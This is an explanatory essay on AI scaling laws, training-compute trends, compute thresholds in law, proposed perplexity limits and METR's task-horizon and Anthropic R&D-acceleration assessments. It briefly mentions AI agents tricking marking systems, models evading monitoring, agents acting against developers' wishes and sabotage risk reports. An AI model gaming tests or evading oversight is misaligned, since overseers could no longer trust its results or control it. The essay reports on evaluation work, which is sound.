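The correction left the main warning intact and arguably made it more urgent, because loss still fell predictably with compute and developers could have been getting more out of the compute they had. Within about two years a rival had found the error and the industry had changed its practice, partly because engineers can compare the loss from every training run with the forecast. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined later doubts about the rule and found that developers could still rely on it. Many now deliberately train a smaller model on more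 text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Chinchilla strengthened the objection that data would run out. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, text was never likely to be the main constraint, but Chinchilla's rule requires developers to double the text each time they double the size of the model, which will exhaust the supply of good writing much sooner. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on an alternative design for Transformers, called the shortage of high-quality text an emerging bottleneck. Its literature review also repeats Hestness and colleagues' finding that most new techniques shift the scaling curve without making it steeper. The shortage has not stopped progress, but it is one reason companies now look for gains beyond training on more text.

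Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws and called some of the relations "mysterious". Without a theory, it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Theorists are still working on an explanation. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) breaks a model's loss down by how much each additional earlier token helps predict the next one, and studies how the loss falls as the model learns to use longer contexts.

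### A reason to build

Companies other than OpenAI took up scaling within two years. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Branwen listed large models from Facebook, Google and DeepMind and complained that researchers who had called GPT-3 disappointing now called it boringly obvious. Branwen had thought in 2020 that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and in 2022 still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its success sent Google and others rushing to compete. In a later note Branwen called this the most important wrong prediction in the essay. These companies responded to customers, a rival's success and results that their own staff could reproduce, and nothing suggests that the essay influenced them.

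The companies made good use of the scaling laws. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, its engineers used the fit to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very accurate. In their formula, aC^b + c, C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Forecasting the result of a very expensive training run makes it much less risky to pay for one.

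AI developers fully accepted Hestness and Kaplan's claim that larger models would work better and that developers could plan for it. In his warning, Branwen instead asked experts to treat the same curve as evidence that powerful AI could come soon, to say in advance what would alarm them, and to take the risks seriously before the models arrived. Building models faster does not meet these requests and may make them harder to meet.

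Some of the researchers who worked most closely on the scaling laws took them as a warning as well as an opportunity. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Mann and Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 helped found Anthropic, which made safety its stated purpose. They argued that if somebody was going to build these systems anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier. Anthropic went on to train larger models too.

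## What happened to the warnings drawn from trends in AI training compute?

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published two years before the company's scaling laws, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of the largest AI systems, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. They found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and advised preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities". The first critics accepted the numbers but disagreed about what followed from them, and some concluded that progress would soon slow.

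### Eighteen doublings in five years

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the computation used to train 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. When a paper described its network fully, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips worked at about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, the chip-based method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the direct count gives 0.0054.

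AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which appeared 61 months earlier. That is about 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months, which amounts to roughly 11.5-fold growth a year. A doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold rise over the whole period.

Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size barely affect the doubling time, which would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months if their figure of 300,000-fold growth were three times too high or too low. Later work showed that the choice of systems matters much more.

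"AI and Compute" argued that the trend could last several more years, because the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. It called for work on safety and malicious use to start at once, and a 2019 addendum asked governments to consider more funding for academic AI research. These requests would have cost little to meet, but they were too vague for anyone to tell whether a government had complied.

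### Why the same curve could mean slower progress

Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied within two months in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). He compared the trend with the price of compute, which was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the growth came mostly from companies buying more chips rather than from better chips. With compute growing about 11-fold a year and its price falling that slowly, the cost of the largest run would have to rise six- to ninefold every year, turning a $10 million project into a $10 billion one in three to four years. Carey concluded that the trend would run into financial and physical limits within the decade, although it might first pass milestones such as the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years.

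Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel went further in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointing out that anyone surprised by the growth in compute had been overestimating how much progress compute produces. Suppose an observer had assumed that compute doubled every two years, and so attributed all of the progress in AI from 2012 to 2018 to about three doublings. On learning that there had been 18, the observer should conclude that each doubling produced about a sixth as much progress as it had seemed to. If the growth was also unsustainable, progress should slow down soon.

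Garfinkel thought the growth in training compute would normally be a reason to worry about future progress. People worry about the future of drug discovery, for example, when companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had instead used the compute trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might be near. Garfinkel accepted that this could follow if there were a threshold, such as the compute of a human brain, beyond which machines could quickly learn most human tasks. The trend would then suggest an earlier date, perhaps five years away instead of ten. But he doubted that anyone could show both where the threshold was and that reaching it would be nearly sufficient for general intelligence.

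Events supported the critics on the trend, since GPT-3, which took more compute to train than any other model of 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. But the evidence went against Garfinkel's conclusion about progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up came at about the same time as models that reason at length before answering. Garfinkel had made his forecast on the condition that nothing major changed, but products such as ChatGPT then gave companies a reason to spend far more, and researchers found ways to get more ability out of each unit of compute.

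### A model that costs more than the US economy

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an analysis by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of what the trend would cost if it continued. If the price of compute stayed constant, a single leading model would cost more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. If the compute a dollar bought doubled every four years, the date moved only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The chips would run out even sooner, since by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

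Changing the assumptions barely moves these dates because the trend grows so fast. If Lohn and Musser had underestimated the supply of chips tenfold, the breaking point would have come only a year later. They concluded that the trend was "likely to break soon" and had perhaps already broken, since the largest language models of 2020 and 2021 fell below the trend line. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms than on huge increases in compute, so they thought governments should invest in talented people instead of trying to outspend their rivals.

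Lohn and Musser's arithmetic was sound, and their estimate that a GPT-4 might cost about $200 million was the right order of magnitude, judging by what Altman later said. But they showed only that compute cannot keep doubling every 3.4 months, and it might still keep doubling every six. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A government would have made a serious mistake if it had taken Lohn and Musser's advice to mean that compute would soon matter less.

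### Fifteen systems or 123?

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) corrected the rate in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using data on 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022.

Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies training compute by about 200,000 over five years, while doubling every 5.7 months multiplies it by about 1,500.

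OpenAI had counted correctly. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years OpenAI had covered, they got a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. The problem was that OpenAI's data ended soon after two outliers. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master with 22 times the compute of any earlier system, and then trained AlphaGo Zero with twice as much as that. Both were near the right-hand end of OpenAI's chart, where extreme points have the most effect on the slope of a fitted line.

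Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain this as two trends. Training compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while from late 2015 rich companies began training a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute, which then grew more slowly. They admitted that they had chosen the models in this group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. The choice hardly affects the main result, because training compute doubled every 5.6 months across all 98 systems from 2010 onwards. Their finding also explains why Alex Lyzhov, who had looked only at record-setting models after 2017, concluded that growth had stalled.

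A later study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the growth since 2010 at 4.1-fold a year, close to the 2022 estimate.

| Estimate | Years covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–18 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Lyzhov | 2018–20 | More than 2 years | Less than 1.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010–22 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–22 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
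| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Since 2010 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |

Sevilla and several of his co-authors went on to found Epoch AI, whose database now covers more than 3,700 models. Companies have become much more secretive about individual training runs since GPT-3, so Epoch AI also tracks chip sales and data centres, which are harder to hide. In 2026 it estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, and that the size of the largest data centre was doubling every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if such trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power.

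### How much compute would be enough?

These trends can be used to predict when powerful AI will arrive only if somebody knows how much compute it takes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in a long draft report on "biological anchors". She wanted to know when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation has four steps.

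1. Estimate the compute that training such a system would have taken with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with biology.
2. Reduce this requirement each year as methods improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three and a half years, up to a limit.
3. Estimate how much compute a dollar buys. She started from about 10^17 operations in 2020 and assumed that the figure would double every two and a half years.
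4. Estimate how much someone would spend on one training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached about 1 per cent of US output.

The first step is the most uncertain. The brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches 32 after about 10^9 seconds, so a brain does roughly 10^24 operations by that age. GPT-3's training took about a third of that. But evolution prepares a child's brain for learning, and engineers' first attempts would probably be less efficient, so Cotra put the median for this anchor much higher. She gave most weight to the three anchors that involve a brain-sized network.

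| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (operations) |
|---|---|
| What a human brain does in growing up | 10^28 |
| A brain-sized network that learns from very short tasks | 10^31 |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of months or years | 10^38 |
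| All the brains in the evolution of animals | 10^41 |

For the anchor with tasks of hours or days, Cotra thought that better methods could eventually cut the compute requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31 operations. By 2045 a dollar would buy about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousand times as many as in 2020. One per cent of US output would be roughly $400 billion, enough to buy 4 × 10^31 operations, so on this anchor the system becomes affordable in the mid-2040s. Cotra's median across all the anchors combined was about 2050.

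In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn about AI, attacked the whole approach in an essay calling it "the trick that never works". He mainly objected that a machine would use computation in a completely different way from a brain, so the brain's total gives hardly any information about the machine's. He also complained that such forecasts tend to predict a date about 30 years after they are made, as Cotra's had. He expected powerful AI well before 2050.

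In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who admired her framework, recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. He thought the requirement in the first step was far too high. Later critics have been especially harsh about the evolution anchor, because it treats the lives of countless animals, each of which had to learn separately, as one enormous training run.

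Her estimate of how fast methods improve was also far too low. Cotra knew that OpenAI researchers had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, but she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two years cuts the compute needed about sixfold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 180-fold. But the assumption of a $1 billion training run in 2025 seems to have been roughly right.

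Yudkowsky took Kokotajlo's revision as evidence for his own objection. If the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, he argued, then people choose the date first and look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo replied that he had changed his mind because he had worked through the model. Yudkowsky is right that the anchors were too loose to settle anything, since they span 13 orders of magnitude. But the rest of the framework identified quantities that outsiders could measure, and the measurements showed where the forecast had gone wrong. The effect of the criticism is harder to judge. Yudkowsky later wrote that his essay had made roughly no difference to Open Philanthropy, and Cotra revised her forecast only after AI had visibly improved.

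### Thresholds in law

Governments eventually acted on training compute, though not in the way OpenAI had asked in 2018. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

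The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model whose training took more than that is presumed to carry "systemic risk". The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

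In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed in 2025 kept the 10^26 threshold and placed the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes the same approach.

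Girish Sastry, who had worked on the 2019 addendum to OpenAI's analysis, and Lennart Heim, one of Sevilla's co-authors, helped write *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024). The paper argued that compute could help governments see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources to beneficial projects and enforce restrictions on dangerous ones. It also warned that badly designed rules could harm privacy and concentrate power.

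A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated if the trend that inspired it continues. Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 operations in 2020. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.1-fold a year from that level, it passes 10^25 operations after about two and a half years, 10^26 after about four and 10^27 in under six. A threshold meant for a handful of extraordinary models soon covers many ordinary ones unless somebody keeps raising it.

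Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known criticism in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Much of the improvement also comes from techniques that add little to training compute, such as letting a model use tools or reason for longer before it answers. She found no scientific basis for choosing 10^26, and noted that the rules did not specify which operations count. She suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining several measures.

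Heim and the legal scholar Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds that summer, mostly by lowering expectations of them. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argued that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an outsider can verify the figure, and measuring it costs almost nothing. They proposed using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and basing the real obligations on tests of what the model can do.

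In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. Outsiders estimate that training its underlying model took between 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations, well below every threshold in these laws. This supports Hooker's argument but does not refute Heim and Koessler's, because a filter can miss some models and still catch most of the important ones. However, a regulator who relies on the filter alone will act late, and the delay will grow each year as methods improve.

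### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures, although competitors would learn from them where the company stood. He suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reported that the proposal came while an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research were alarming many people in the industry.

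On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which OpenAI called for in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Eight years earlier, Brockman had used the compute trend to argue that very capable AI might be near.

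Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, because it also reflects better methods. A developer who gets twice as much out of the same chips will achieve a lower perplexity but be no closer to a compute threshold. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment making this point from an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally. Cotra, who now works at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

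Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and ignores reinforcement learning, in which it then practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

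According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would hardly have affected most of what OpenAI released in that time, including its first reasoning models. Perplexity began to fall quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would react. A developer could change its training to make the measured loss look worse without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Small distortions matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the formula fitted for GPT-3, doubling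 the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 per cent, so a slightly different choice of text could hide a much larger training run.

A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants developers to track loss together with how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

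As a competitor, Kaplan has an interest in which measure is chosen, but independent critics reached a similar view. Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project and urgently want it to slow down, judged that a simple limit on perplexity would do some good but less than other ways of slowing development. They noted that Pachocki himself had listed four problems, including the difficulty of comparing labs and the neglect of progress outside pretraining.

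Outsiders would also find progress harder to measure if perplexity replaced compute. Amodei and Hernandez could estimate the compute used in most training runs from published papers, and Epoch AI can still learn a good deal from chip sales and data centres. Only the developer can measure the perplexity of an unreleased model. The result also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of suitable text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this may have distorted the shape of its curve. A shared limit would need a common test and somebody independent to run it. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that it planned to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessors.

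## How have AI companies responded to outside measurements since 2025?

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what work AI models can do by giving them tasks that people have also done. Compute, which measures what goes into a model, and perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, don't show this. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it and given it access to models and free use of them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks, then removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

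### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is a model equipped with tools for writing and running programs. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An agent then tries each task six times,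 and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the marking system. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 15 minutes, compared with a 50 per cent horizon of an hour.

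In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure. The best models of the time nearly always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50 per cent horizon, about 50 minutes, and the record had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached eight hours in early 2027. On METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours a year earlier.

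People often took the chart to mean more than METR claimed. The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire, not an experienced employee, two hours. Tasks of similar length also differ in how hard they are for a model. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. METR's other studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

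Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the harsher criticisms that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. A biased sample affects the level more than the trend. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because progress on tidy tasks could be faster than progress on ordinary work.

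### Running out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 of the models again.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
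| 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. METR thought the new set was better but acknowledged that it probably measured something slightly different. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

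The uncertainty in METR's estimates then grew quickly. When an agent passes nearly every task, the estimated task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one or two results can change it a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Cotra, who had joined METR, did not take the exact number literally, but she still concluded that her January guess of a 24-hour record by the end of the year had been too cautious. In May METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

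On 20 November METR published a new version of its time horizon plot. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented it and warned that the abilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning.

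### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A time horizon describes a finished model. METR also wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of the next model, which only the developers' own data could show. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that Anthropic invited METR to examine this while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

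According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

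Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple had been near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

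When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The explanation matters because Anthropic's safety threshold compares the current pace with the company's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, doubling that pace would not amount to doubling its fastest sustained pace.

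METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data by a single jump in the spring of 2026. With the newer internal models included, a lasting change of pace was much more likely.

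Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. If better methods and more training compute had each contributed half of earlier progress, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and computing power equal weight, tripling research output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra thought the figure was about ten, because new ideas get harder to find.

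In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times faster. That seems consistent with a doubling of overall progress, but staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 times would be enough to double overall progress. If the required speed-up could be either 3.5 or 10 times, the conversion cannot show whether Anthropic has reached a doubling.

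### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of progress in methods, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts for future models.

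Anthropic said it had redacted confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote OpenAI's scaling laws and is now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he also admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning.

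The reason is plausible, since describing exactly how AI speeds up research would help other companies do the same, and people worried about the pace of AI should not want that. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell from the published report which motive explains a given deletion. Anthropic does not consider every internal measure too sensitive to publish. A month later, Kaplan released its figures on loss.

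Earlier in the year, companies had withheld much less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for a study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redaction mattered to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. Rivals would probably gain far more from knowing how fast a company improves its models than from knowing how well it supervises its agents.

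### From "less than two" to "met"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets safety commitments that depend on what the company's models can do. One threshold concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had published about this in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR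 calculated 1.97 from the private figures and judged that the public wording understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document that Anthropic filed with the SEC before selling shares, and is the source for the November filings in the table. A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a new model.

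| Date in 2026 | Where | Anthropic's or METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| By July | System card for a Mythos model | Speed-up "well short of" two |
| August | Public risk report | Less than two |
| August | Private version of that report | Just under two, plausibly more |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| 2 November | Amended share filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
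| 5 November | METR's assessment | About two |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Threshold met |

Anthropic based the 10 November decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It makes sense for a policy to count expectations, because tests can show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the material it had removed from METR's report included its own forecasts for future models.

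### How much did METR change?

The filing of 2 November shows that Anthropic was already close to saying it had met the threshold before METR published its report. The report therefore may not have prompted Anthropic's announcement, even though the announcement came only five days after it. METR could still have influenced Anthropic earlier, since Anthropic must have read METR's draft to redact it, and the two groups had been discussing the same data since August.

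Anthropic had other reasons to say more. Its own estimates were rising, and a company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out a serious risk. Amodei, its chief executive, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. METR's numbers came from Anthropic's records, so both groups could have reached the same conclusion separately.

METR has influenced how Anthropic describes its risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. Anthropic had already shared redacted and unredacted drafts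 with METR in 2025 for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025).

There is less evidence that METR changed how Anthropic builds AI. The company's plans for after it crosses the threshold include recording important development work, using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, testing models more thoroughly for bad behaviour, and publishing further reports. It makes stronger recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would take in outside evaluators but slow down only if its rivals did too. By early December, Anthropic had adopted METR's rough number and applied its own policy's label to it, but after less than a month it is hard to judge whether the company's practice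 has changed.

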